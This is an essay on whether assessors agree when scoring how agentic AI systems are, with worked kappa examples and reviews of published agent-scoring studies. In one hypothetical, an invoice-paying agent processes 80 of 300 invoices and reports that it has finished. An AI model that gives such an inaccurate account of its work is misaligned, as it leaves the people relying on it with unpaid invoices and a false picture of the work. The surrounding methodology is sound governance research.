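# Inter-rater agreement when assessors score how agentic an AI system is

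## The properties being scored and what agreement means

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same cases independently reach the same judgement. Doctors measure it to find out, for example, whether two obstetricians would agree on whether a fetal heart trace is normal. The same question now arises when people assess AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as sending emails, editing files or moving money. An ordinary chatbot only produces an answer. Agents differ a great deal in their agenticness, which is the degree to which an AI system pursues goals and acts on the world without detailed instruction or human intervention.

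Lawmakers and companies could base duties on how agentic an AI system is. A trained assessor would score the system against a rubric (the written criteria and score levels), and the scores would place it in a tier with its own duties, perhaps human sign-off on certain actions or regular outside testing. These duties are fair only if the score does not depend on who gives it. If two trained assessors would put the same system in different tiers, the developer's duties depend on which one scores it, and a rival with a nearly identical product may escape them. Developers who can choose their assessor will also quickly learn which assessors give low scores.

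Careful assessors can place the same AI system at different levels because of a one-point disagreement. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) proposed scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, averaging the scores and increasing oversight as the average rises. They gave a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer an average of about 3.0, and level 3 begins at exactly 3.0. An assessor who scored the same assistant one point lower on a single dimension would get 2.8, which is level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari call their cut-offs provisional and say that the reliability of human scoring is unresolved.

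### Four characteristics, each a matter of degree

Much of the vocabulary for scoring agents goes back to Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They wanted to anticipate the harms of systems that were only beginning to appear, and they named four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal that its operators or designers have set "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished".
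- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening, that is, with no human in the loop.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve "a particular quantifiable objective".
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers have designed or trained the system to make decisions that depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, to make predictions over a long horizon, or both.

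Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example. With a search engine, the person types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would work through the literature on the internet by itself, as WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that could browse the web, already did to some extent. The user would no longer need to say which papers were relevant, and would not be able to.

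Each definition describes a degree, and Chan and colleagues chose this deliberately. Psychologists, sociologists and AI researchers mean different things by agency. Chan and colleagues treat a system as having more agency the more of the four characteristics it shows, rather than picking one meaning and setting a cutoff. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of how researchers evaluate agents, also favors a spectrum over a yes-or-no definition. It points out that the classic AI definition excludes so little that a thermostat counts as an agent, since it perceives its environment and acts on it.

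A legal duty either applies to a system or does not, so a law cannot rely on a spectrum of agency alone. Someone has to divide the spectrum into score levels and choose the cut-off, the score at which a system moves from one tier to the next. Chan and colleagues propose neither levels nor a cut-off, which is reasonable because they were writing about harms and had no scoring instrument in mind.

The wording of the four characteristics has also changed in later use. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed agents, adopted them "loosely" and rewrote them. It defines long-term planning as reasoning about how to approach a problem, constructing a plan and executing it step by step. Suppose a game-playing program learned by trial and error, and each of its moves depends on earlier ones, but it never draws up a plan. It would score high on long-term planning under the 2023 definition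 and quite possibly low under the 2025 one, so two assessors could disagree about it because they had read different papers.

Autonomy, the term used in the EU's AI Act, is not one of the four properties. Chan and colleagues say it corresponds mostly to directness of impact and overlaps somewhat with the other three, but they keep it separate from agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so on this account they are autonomous without being agentic.

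A hypothetical agent that handles a company's invoices shows why scoring is difficult. It reads emails from suppliers, matches invoices to orders and pays those under 1,000 euros without approval. Larger invoices go to a person in the accounts department. An assessor who scores directness of impact by the most direct thing the agent does will give it a high score, because small payments leave the bank with no human involved. An assessor who looks at the total amount paid may find that most of it passes through the accounts department, and give a middle score. Both readings fit the definition. Underspecification is also hard to score. The company has fixed the sequence of reading, matching and paying in advance, which points to a low score. But nobody has told the agent how to recognise an invoice buried in a chatty email, or what to do when a delivery is one box short, which points to a higher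 score.

### Where goal persistence fits

Goal persistence is how far a system keeps pursuing an objective over many steps, through setbacks and over time. Regulators who worry about agents probably worry about the persistent ones. Persistence overlaps with goal-directedness and long-term planning in the list by Chan and colleagues, but neither of those definitions mentions setbacks. A system could write a careful forty-step plan and give up at the first error message. A ten-line script that retries a failed payment every hour for a year is extremely persistent, although it does no planning.

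Philosophers of biology worked on this before AI researchers did. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat persistence and plasticity as the two signature properties of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards a goal after being pushed off it, as when a homing torpedo follows the noise of passing whales for a while and then turns back towards the ship. Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea built a measure for each and applied both to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. They concluded that the two properties are partly independent and that goal-directedness comes in degrees. They said they were not looking for a threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, so even a good measurement of persistence would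 leave the regulator to choose the cut-off.

Writers on AI agents use "persistence" to mean several things. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists goal persistence separately from planning and defines it as commitment to long-term objectives when the environment changes or other influences compete. The corresponding failure is goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its intended goal. *Push Your Agent* (2026) uses a much narrower measure, which is whether an agent keeps working until an outside checker confirms that it has completed a set number of valid items. The strongest agents in those tests finished many of the 50-item tasks but did far worse on the 100-item tasks.

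*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, distinguishes five kinds of persistence and recommends reporting them separately. A system may keep the thread of a conversation, pause a task and resume it later, store procedures it has learned, act in an environment that keeps changing when the agent isn't observing it, or retain credentials and permissions after the original exchange has ended. The invoice agent could differ on all of these. Suppose it waits two weeks for a supplier to answer a query and then resumes work on it, but on a busy day it processes 80 of 300 invoices and reports that it has finished. One careful assessor scores goal persistence high because of the two-week wait, while another scores it low because of the 220 unprocessed invoices. More care would not resolve their disagreement, because the rubric doesn't specify which kind of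 persistence to score.

Splitting the property in two does not always help. Chiappetta and Mahari score "purpose" (a stable goal) separately from "temporal commitment" (keeping at it over time). Level 3 for purpose requires a system to hold its goals through distractors or moderate perturbations, while level 3 for temporal commitment requires it to maintain long-term plans under mild perturbation. If an assessor interrupts an agent halfway through a long task and the agent resumes, that observation seems to count towards both scores, so the equal-weight average counts it twice. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, places Chiappetta and Mahari's whole test under goal-directed behaviour and has a separate dimension, temporal coherence, for consistency of memory, context and intent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026)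 instead combines long-term planning, subgoals and interdependent decisions over time into a single criterion, "goal complexity". In practice, an agent met it if it could reliably make three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a search or a payment) on its own and could take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.

### Assessors can agree and all be wrong

Assessors should agree well when they count tool calls, since two people counting the same calls will usually get the same number. Agreement means that assessors give the same score. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Assessors can agree that a system made three tool calls and still not know whether it can pursue a complex goal.

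Assessors can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as a fingerprint case shows. In March 2004 the FBI Laboratory identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as the source of a print on a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed examiner from outside the FBI all reached that conclusion. The Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian national, and the FBI released Mayfield after 14 days in custody, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recounts in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

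The original investigation by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the two prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten corresponding points. It also found that the FBI examiners had reasoned in a circle, because details in Mayfield's known prints led them to see features in the blurred print that were not there. When the Spanish police reported in April that their own comparison was negative, the laboratory treated the agreement of its examiners as a reason to stop looking, and declared itself "absolutely confident" before it had learned why the Spanish disagreed.

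Oversimplifying a rubric can also raise agreement. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on research into AI in education, gives the example of observers who score student engagement by counting raised hands. They will agree very well but miss the student who is listening intently and saying nothing. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, also warns against oversimplified guidelines and adds that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the cases rather than faulty scoring. Staufer and colleagues needed their three-call rule only to decide which products belonged in a catalogue, and it seems adequate for that. A regulator who used it to define a legal tier would get consistent scores but would place many modest office tools in the same tier as far more capable agents.

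The fingerprint examiners could find out that they were wrong, because a particular finger had left the print. Agenticness may have no such fact to check scores against. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main target is a formal definition that counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues some goal predicts its behaviour well. They take the definition's own example, a mouse in a maze with cheese, and ask what the mouse's goal is. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or the end of hunger, and the answer changes the measurement. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The invoice agent presents the same problem, since its goal could be to pay suppliers, to pay only correct invoices, or to empty the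 inbox.

If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, their argument poses a real but limited problem for scoring. A rubric can define the goal as whatever the operator instructed the agent to do, and assessors can then check whether the agent keeps working towards it. This definition is a convention, like many in law, and it is valid if it picks out the systems that the duty was meant for. The argument affects goal persistence most. It hardly affects directness of impact, because whether a person approved a payment before it left the bank is a matter of record. Underspecification probably lies in between, because assessors can read the instructions an agent received but still have to judge how concrete they are.

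Agreement is still necessary. If two assessors give the same system different scores on the same rubric, either at least one score is wrong under that rubric or the rubric doesn't settle the case. Agreement is also easier to check, since it takes only two assessors and a set of cases.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two assessors each score the same 50 systems as high or low on directness of impact. The figures are invented.

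| | Assessor B: high | Assessor B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: high | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Assessor A: low | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the two assessors give the same score. Here they agree on 30 highs and 10 lows, so raw agreement is 40 out of 50 cases, or 0.80.

That figure flatters them. Both assessors say "high" most of the time, and two people who do so will often coincide even if neither has looked closely at the systems. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the correction by imagining that each assessor tosses a weighted coin, which comes up "high" as often as that assessor actually said "high". Assessor A said it for 35 systems of 50, a share of 0.70, and so did Assessor B. Two such coins would both land on "high" with probability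 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and both on "low" with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is then

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. By chance, the assessors would be expected to agree on 29 of the 50 systems. They agreed on 40, which is 11 of the 21 possible additional agreements. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These assessors disagreed on 20 per cent of the systems, a little under half the 42 per cent expected by chance. Other kappa-type statistics define chance differently, and kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all cases fall in one category (the prevalence effect).

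If a "high" score triggers a duty, a developer would want to know how often the outcome depends on who does the scoring, which neither number shows directly. At least one assessor scored 40 of the 50 systems "high", and the two assessors disagreed on 10 of those 40, or one in four.

In this example the conflicting calls split evenly, five each way, so neither assessor is stricter than the other. If all ten went the same way, with Assessor A saying "high" and Assessor B "low", raw agreement would still be 0.80. Chance agreement would drop slightly, to 0.56, and kappa would rise to about 0.55, a marginal improvement. But developers would face a different kind of unfairness, because those assigned to Assessor A would get the harsher assessor. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with this pattern. Two obstetricians classify 20 heart traces and agree on 17, for a kappa of 0.69,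 and in all three disputed traces the same obstetrician sees an abnormality. Training might remove a steady difference in strictness. Conflicts in both directions more likely come from the rubric, or from systems like the invoice agent that fit two score levels about equally well.

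## How far assessors of AI agents have agreed so far

Researchers have published many scales for AI agents but have rarely tested whether two people apply them the same way. The closest thing to a direct test, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), involved three researchers and ten applications. To measure autonomy, the researchers inspected the agents' code rather than running them, because running an agent costs money and can cause the harm that the measurement should anticipate.

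### Ten applications scored from their code

All ten applications use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. Five are the most popular projects that depend on it, and Cihon and colleagues chose the other five, such as AutoGen Studio, for their significance. The three researchers scored each application on five attributes. The impact attributes are actions (what the system can do) and environment (how much of its surroundings it can reach). The oversight attributes are orchestration (whether the agents' interactions follow a fixed course), human-in-the-loop (when the system has to consult a person) and observability (whether anybody can see what it is doing). Each attribute has three levels, and the researchers chose between them by looking for particular settings, or flags, in the code.

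| Attribute | Flag in the code | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | At most one turn, or never called | More than one turn | No limit set | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop | `human_input_mode` | ALWAYS | TERMINATE, or a mixture | NEVER | 0.65 |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Docker on, no browser configured | Docker on, browser configured | Docker off | 0.60 |
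| Observability | Search for logs, displays and `reply_func` | A display for the user | Caching, logging or tracing | No logging | 0.47 |
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Code execution off | Off, but the agent has instructions to execute functions | Not switched off | 0.30 |

Fleiss' kappa, which extends the kappa measure of agreement to more than two assessors, was 0.64 over all five attributes together. Cihon and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but by their own threshold, agreement on environment, observability and actions was not substantial.

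The researchers give a reason for each low figure. The AutoGen flag for actions does not show whether an application acts through tools its developer wrote or through a second framework. For observability, the researchers had trouble deciding when a debugging log also gives the user a real view of what the agent is doing. For environment, an agent inside a container may still reach other systems through API calls (requests from one program to another). In all three cases the flag covers less than the attribute does, so each researcher had to judge the rest.

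The kappa of 0.30 for actions probably understates how often the researchers agreed, because of the prevalence effect. In their consensus scores, eight of the ten applications were at the highest level for actions. If the individual scores were spread in the same proportions, a kappa of 0.30 means that two researchers chose the same level for actions about 78 per cent of the time. The same rough calculation gives about 80 per cent for orchestration, which has the highest kappa, and about 74 per cent for observability, which would then be the weakest attribute. With only ten applications, all these figures are sensitive to small changes in scoring. One researcher changing one score for actions could move kappa by more than 0.1.

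By this estimate, two researchers differed on roughly one score in five. These differences add up in a rule that uses several attributes. If the differences were independent, the two researchers would have agreed on all five attributes for only about three applications in ten. Differences probably cluster in applications that are hard to score, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

The human-in-the-loop result is the most instructive for a regulator, because agreement was only 0.65 even though the flag has just three possible values. One difficulty is that an application can contain several agents, each with its own setting. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in much the same way, with one sub-agent that needs a human and others that carry out the work without one. Such a mixture belongs at the middle level under the flag definitions, but the consensus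 scores put GraphRAG at the lowest level of autonomy and Dream Team at the highest. An assessor would have the same trouble with the invoice agent, which makes small payments unsupervised and large ones under supervision.

Cihon and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which one agent asks for approval only after trying several ways of retrieving information and another asks after every mouse click. They suspect that which agent is more autonomous depends on the kind of action that needs approval, but the rubric has no place to record that.

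The scoring left out how specific the agent's goals are, how it interacts with other agents, and what it falls back on when something fails. These depend on the model and how it is deployed, not just on the framework's code, so Cihon and colleagues expect that scoring them will require more than code inspection. Goal specificity is the omitted item closest to underspecification. Goal persistence is also missing, although a limit on the number of turns restricts how long an agent can continue. Of the three properties, the three researchers came close to testing only directness of impact.

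### Nearly identical ratings, different levels

A small disagreement has legal consequences only when it moves a system across a cut-off. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's final level changes on repeat assessment, using 30 agents whose code is public. Language models did all the judging. They judged engineering maturity, meaning how well the developers have built in mechanisms that keep an agent reliable, safe and observable. This is different from agenticness, and a very agentic system may do well or badly on it.

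A program collected up to 90,000 characters of documentation, configuration and code for each agent. Three judges, all Claude models from Anthropic, then rated 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether something stops a run from continuing indefinitely. They were told to abstain if the answer might be in a file they had not seen. If at least two judges gave a usable rating for a capability, the median became the agent's rating for it, and fixed rules turned these ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes". Nobody ran the agents, and the rules allow at most two stripes without evidence from runs, so the test covered only levels 0, 1 and 2.

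Two rules, which Naik and colleagues call gates, decided most of the levels. An agent gets no stripes if it rates below 1 on any of four basics, such as whether someone else could get it running. It gets at most one stripe if it rates below 2 on any of the main safety capabilities, such as whether actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval. When the judges could not rate one of these capabilities, the rules gave a range of levels, with the lower end as the headline level.

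A new panel of judges read the same evidence files and gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level as the first panel, for a kappa of 0.79. Naik and colleagues also compared two panels on 22 agents after a revision of their software had changed most of the evidence files. The panels agreed on 11 agents, but kappa was 0.09 because panels assigning levels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about ten.

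The ratings behind those 22 pairs of levels were nevertheless very close. Where both panels rated a capability, they gave the same rating 84.1 per cent of the time and came within one point of each other 99.8 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and allows for missing scores and ordered scales, was 0.81.

Both results are true because the 99.8 per cent covers only the capabilities that both panels rated, 647 out of 871. In another 116 cases only one panel gave a rating, which is more than the 103 cases in which a rating went up or down. Alpha treats the 116 as missing data, but a missing rating can still change a level. Suppose one evidence file includes the code that defines an agent's tools and the other doesn't. The panel that sees the code rates the tool descriptions 2, and the agent gets one stripe. The panel that doesn't see it abstains, so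 the basics cannot be settled under the rules and the headline level is zero, even though the panels have not disagreed about any rating.

Agreement within one point is also easy to reach on this scale. Nearly nine in ten of the first panel's ratings were a 1 or a 2, and ratings drawn at random in the same proportions would fall within one point of each other about 89 per cent of the time. A single point can also decide how many stripes an agent gets. Nine agents had one stripe because of a single safety capability rated below 2. A regulator who saw only the within-one-point figure would not know that half of the levels had changed.

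The evidence seems to have mattered more than the choice of judges. The first panel's results lacked 22 ratings that feed the gates, across 15 agents, and in every case the material was in the release but not in the evidence file. For three agents, the program had cut off the README, the introductory document, after 6,000 characters, so the judges could not see the instructions for running the agent. In a separate comparison, two panels read identical files on eight agents and every agent kept its level, though Naik and colleagues did not choose the agents at random.

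They also rebuilt the files for nine agents at the same length, this time starting with files whose names suggested a safeguard. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, while two panels reading the same file differed on 6 of 54. None of the nine agents changed level.

The poor result of 11 out of 22 depends partly on the rule for missing ratings, which Naik and colleagues adopted after seeing their first results. The earlier rule ignored missing ratings at the gates. Under that rule, 26 of the 30 agents would have had one stripe, and two panels would probably have matched far more often, but an agent could also have passed on evidence that nobody had looked at.

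Claude judges are less independent of one another than people are. The same version of Claude Sonnet wrote 87 of the first panel's 90 sets of answers, so the judges probably share whatever misreadings that model tends to make. Naik and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as evidence of consistency and do not claim that the ratings are correct.

One of the 40 capabilities, whether consequential actions wait for approval or face some other constraint, comes close to directness of impact. When one judge found that an agent fell short on this, another judge found the same 82 per cent of the time. The figure was 42 per cent for keeping untrusted text apart from the agent's instructions, and 25 per cent for reporting failures properly. The item is still an imperfect stand-in for directness of impact, because judges were told to give a 2 when an agent had no way to violate a property. An agent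 that cannot act on the world at all could therefore get the same rating as one that acts with safeguards.

### Checking an entry is not scoring it again

The 2025 AI Agent Index has a much lower rate of disagreement. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents and found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries, or 2.7 per cent. Seven of them made the entries, each handling particular categories of field for all 30 agents, after calibration exercises in which the group refined its instructions. At least one other member of the group then reviewed every entry, and they settled the 37 discrepancies by discussion. Afterwards they had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, research the fields on the web, and a person compared its answers with theirs. They also sent each company a draft and received substantive comments on only four agents.

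Having a reviewer check existing entries is a sensible way to build a catalogue, and it will catch a wrong price or an overlooked document, but it does not measure inter-rater agreement. The reviewer starts from an existing answer and has to find a reason to object to it, while an independent assessor has to produce an answer from the evidence. Debatable but defensible entries will therefore mostly go unchanged. Many of the fields also have plain factual answers that don't require a rubric, such as the developer's legal name or place of incorporation.

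The autonomy level is the field that most resembles a score for agenticness. Staufer and colleagues took its five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Many entries are ranges. ChatGPT Agent is at levels 2 to 4, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is at levels 1 to 4 because it can either plan with the user or work through many steps without approval. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing them and at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers.

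The ranges describe these products fairly, but they make agreement hard to define. If a second assessor had put ChatGPT Agent at levels 1 to 4, it is unclear whether that would count as agreement. A rule that applies from level 3 would have to settle this question, which the Index could leave open.

Independent double scoring tends to reveal more disagreement. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on AI models in seven categories, and pairs of them independently scored a random sample. They gave the same score to 333 of 390 items and differed on 14.6 per cent, more than five times the rate in the Index. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published when a model came out and 0.83 for later ones. The comparison with the Index is loose, because scoring reports is a different task from filling in a catalogue, but it suggests that a review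 procedure may miss some disagreement.

A similar exercise, which scored studies rather than AI agents, gave a much lower kappa. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed how well existing research supports the worry that people could lose control of AI agents. Three of them independently rated each study as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient on three kinds of validity, giving 75 scores in all. All three agreed on 60 per cent of these, and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest.

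Fleiss' kappa was only 0.24, largely because 78.7 per cent of marks were "caution". Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such skew, was 0.67. The three assessors had also seen AI-generated critiques of the studies, and the procedure did not strictly separate these from the human scoring, so some of the agreement may come from their shared exposure to the critiques.

Uuk and colleagues also examined how a stricter or more lenient reading of the same rubric would have changed their conclusions. For most properties, the verdict changed by one step. For situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, it went from "highly implausible" under the strict reading to "weakly plausible" under the lenient one.

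### Judgements close to the three properties

People have also scored things that resemble agenticness without scoring agents, and they agreed most where the evidence more or less stated the answer. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), software developers wrote about how much autonomy they would accept from AI in their work, and two researchers sorted the answers into five levels. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes large gaps between scores more than small ones, was 0.94. The scheme also had labels for answers that fell between two levels, an option that legal tiers cannot offer.

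Agreement was lower when the assessors had to sum up a whole course of events. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two authors independently rated how much each of 20 people had delegated to AI during a work session, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level for ten sessions and were never more than one level apart, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.65. If each level carried its own legal duties, however, the duties would have depended on the assessor in the other ten sessions. Agreement was higher on codes for the separate phases of the work (planning, implementing, reviewing and the outcome), at 91.2 per cent with a kappa of 0.84. Narrower questions may be easier to agree on, although 20 sessions is a small sample.

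In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists, including doctoral students and engineers from universities and AI companies, rated how far current AI could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement each task would still need. Alpha was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement. Agreement was modest even though the specialists knew the technology well and the procedure included extra reviews to keep ratings of the same task from spreading too widely. The specialists were rating tasks in general, not a particular system, so an assessor with an evidence file might find the job easier.

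Agreement has been lowest when people assess records of what agents did. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people read through runs of autonomous agents and marked where someone should have stepped in, and whether to pause the agent, ask it to reflect or ask for clarification. Alpha for the location of the interventions was 0.047, barely above chance, and no type of intervention had an alpha above 0.23. One of the three never used "pause". For the same stretch near the end of a run, one person chose clarification, another chose reflection, and the third divided it between pausing and reflecting.

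That task is harder than scoring a property because assessors must identify an exact moment. It still matters for goal persistence, since an assessor would often have to use this kind of log to judge whether an agent is still pursuing its objective at step 60 or has begun to drift.

### Scales that only one person has applied

No published study appears to have had two or more people independently score AI agents for underspecification or goal persistence. Naik and colleagues built a collection of 1,659 records on AI agents in October 2026 and examined the maturity, readiness and governance models they found. None of these models came with figures on how well assessors agree when assigning its levels, and neither did Chiappetta and Mahari's scale.

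Only one assessor has applied the published rubric that comes closest to measuring goal persistence. That rubric, *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), scores AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including temporal persistence and goal formation. Each level has a yes-or-no test that an assessor can apply without seeing the code. Each dimension gets two scores, one for when the system is working for a user and one for when it is idle. Claude Code, for example, scores 3 for goal formation while working and 0 while idle.

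The names of the dimensions are a little misleading here. Temporal persistence is about memory and a stable identity across sessions, so an agent could score well on it and still abandon every difficult task. Goal formation is closer to measuring persistence at a task, since level 3 requires the system to adapt its sub-goals to reach an assigned objective. But level 4 requires the system to generate its own long-term objectives, so an agent that worked stubbornly for a month on an assigned objective would apparently stop at level 3, the same level as one that adapted its plan once and finished in an hour.

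Presgraves scored six systems alone, including Airi, a companion system that he develops. Airi scored highest, averaging 3.71 while in use against 2.43 for the next highest. He had observed Airi for about eleven months but scored the other five provisionally, mostly from public documentation. He discloses all of this and says that the scale's inter-rater reliability is unknown and its scores are provisional.

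Presgraves's account of Airi also shows where a second assessor might disagree with him. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must do something that comes from its own internal state and not from a schedule. Airi has a background process that wakes on a timer. Presgraves treats the timer as only a mechanism, because what Airi does after waking depends on its state, so he gives it a 4 on most of the idle dimensions. He acknowledges that someone who regarded the timer as a schedule would cap the affected scores at 2. Two assessors could therefore agree about everything Airi did and still score it two levels apart.

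## Defining the object, the evidence and the criteria

The dispute over Airi's timer comes from the wording of one criterion. Assessors can also disagree before they apply any criteria, because they have different versions of a system in mind or have read different documents about it. A regulator who wants matching scores has to settle what the assessors are scoring and which evidence they may use before wording the criteria.

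### Which version of the system gets the score

The name "Claude Code" can mean the Claude model, the product that Anthropic sells, that product with particular settings, or a copy that a bank has connected to its own servers. Staufer and colleagues scored the product, so they gave it a range of levels, from 1 to 4. A range can cover the whole scale, as in their example of a chat product whose ordinary chat is at level 1 and whose "deep research" mode, which searches and reads at length by itself, is at levels 3 to 5. One assessor could try the chat and give the product a 1, another could try the research mode and give it a 5, and both would be accurate about what they saw.

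Scoring models instead of systems would leave far fewer objects to score, since nearly all 30 agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But a model has little directness of impact of its own. The model inside the invoice agent, for example, cannot pay anybody until someone connects it to a bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They note that efficacy depends largely on the environment and the tools, so one model can have very different profiles in different systems.

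A model's capabilities are also a poor guide to what people let it do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In real use of Claude Code, the median turn (the stretch from a user's prompt until Claude stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how hard a task is for people and Anthropic measured elapsed time. Still, an assessor who scored goal persistence from METR's estimate would probably give a higher score than one who used Anthropic's turn lengths.

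At the other extreme, a regulator could have every deployment scored separately. This would give the most accurate picture but produce too many scores to manage. It would also split the evidence between two companies. With HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, the customer decides which events trigger an agent and which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform cannot foresee every way customers will use such an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model.

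That leaves scoring the product in a stated configuration, either the default or the most capable one. The default is easier to agree on because the developer documents it. Claude Code, for example, asks new customers for approval before each action. But customers change the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that the share passed 40 per cent by 750 sessions. A score for the default would describe most sessions but miss a large minority. A developer could also easily lower the score by shipping a product with every approval switched on and a single button that turns them all off.

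For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues instead recorded the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. This closes the loophole, and if a duty is meant to prevent rare but serious harm, the rarely used settings may be the ones that matter. However, many flexible products would score near the top, whatever most of their customers do with them. Assessors also have to find the most capable configuration, and they may disagree about what "readily" covers. One might count only the settings menu, while another also counts a line in a configuration file or a third-party add-on. Presgraves left out anything available only through third-party extensions. Elsewhere in their method, Staufer and colleagues include only agents that work without software engineering expertise. A regulator could apply the same limit and count any setting that the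 developer documents and that a customer can change without programming.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) proposes certificates that would fit this approach. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given a stated model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and would have to renew the certificate after a significant change, such as adding a tool that can alter a database. A developer who wanted a lower score could then get one by removing a mode or locking it.

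For duties on developers, the most capable documented configuration seems the better object to score, with the default configuration's score recorded next to it. Claude Code would then have two clearly defined scores instead of the range the Index gives it. For duties on a company that uses an agent, the natural object is the agent as that company has set it up.

### What the evidence file can show

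Assessors who agree on what they are scoring also need the same evidence, because changing only the evidence files changed many agents' levels in the AgentStripes tests. Four kinds of evidence are available, and none covers all three properties well.

| Evidence | Underspecification | Goal persistence | Directness of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The kinds of request that the developer says the agent can handle | Advertised features such as memory and scheduled runs | Which actions need approval, at least on paper |
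| Code and settings | Whether the developer has fixed the steps, and which tools the agent may choose | Turn limits, time limits and retry rules | Approval settings, spending limits and access rights |
| Logs | Which decisions people made and which the agent made | Whether the agent resumed after errors and delays, if the log covers whole sessions | Whether a person approved a given action, if the approval left a trace |
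| Test runs | What the agent does with a bare goal | What it does when a tester blocks or interrupts it | What it does when nobody answers its request for approval |

Documents are easy to collect and anyone can check them, but they can be incomplete. Staufer and colleagues used only public information, ran no experiments, and found no information for 227 of their 1,350 entries. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way for a user to stop them, although they run autonomously. Documents also go out of date. Presgraves scored most of his systems from a fixed snapshot of May 2026, and where a company's claims conflicted with the documented behaviour of its product, he scored the behaviour. He later raised one of Airi's scores because of features it had gained in June. An evidence file therefore needs a date and a version number, or two assessors may be scoring different releases.

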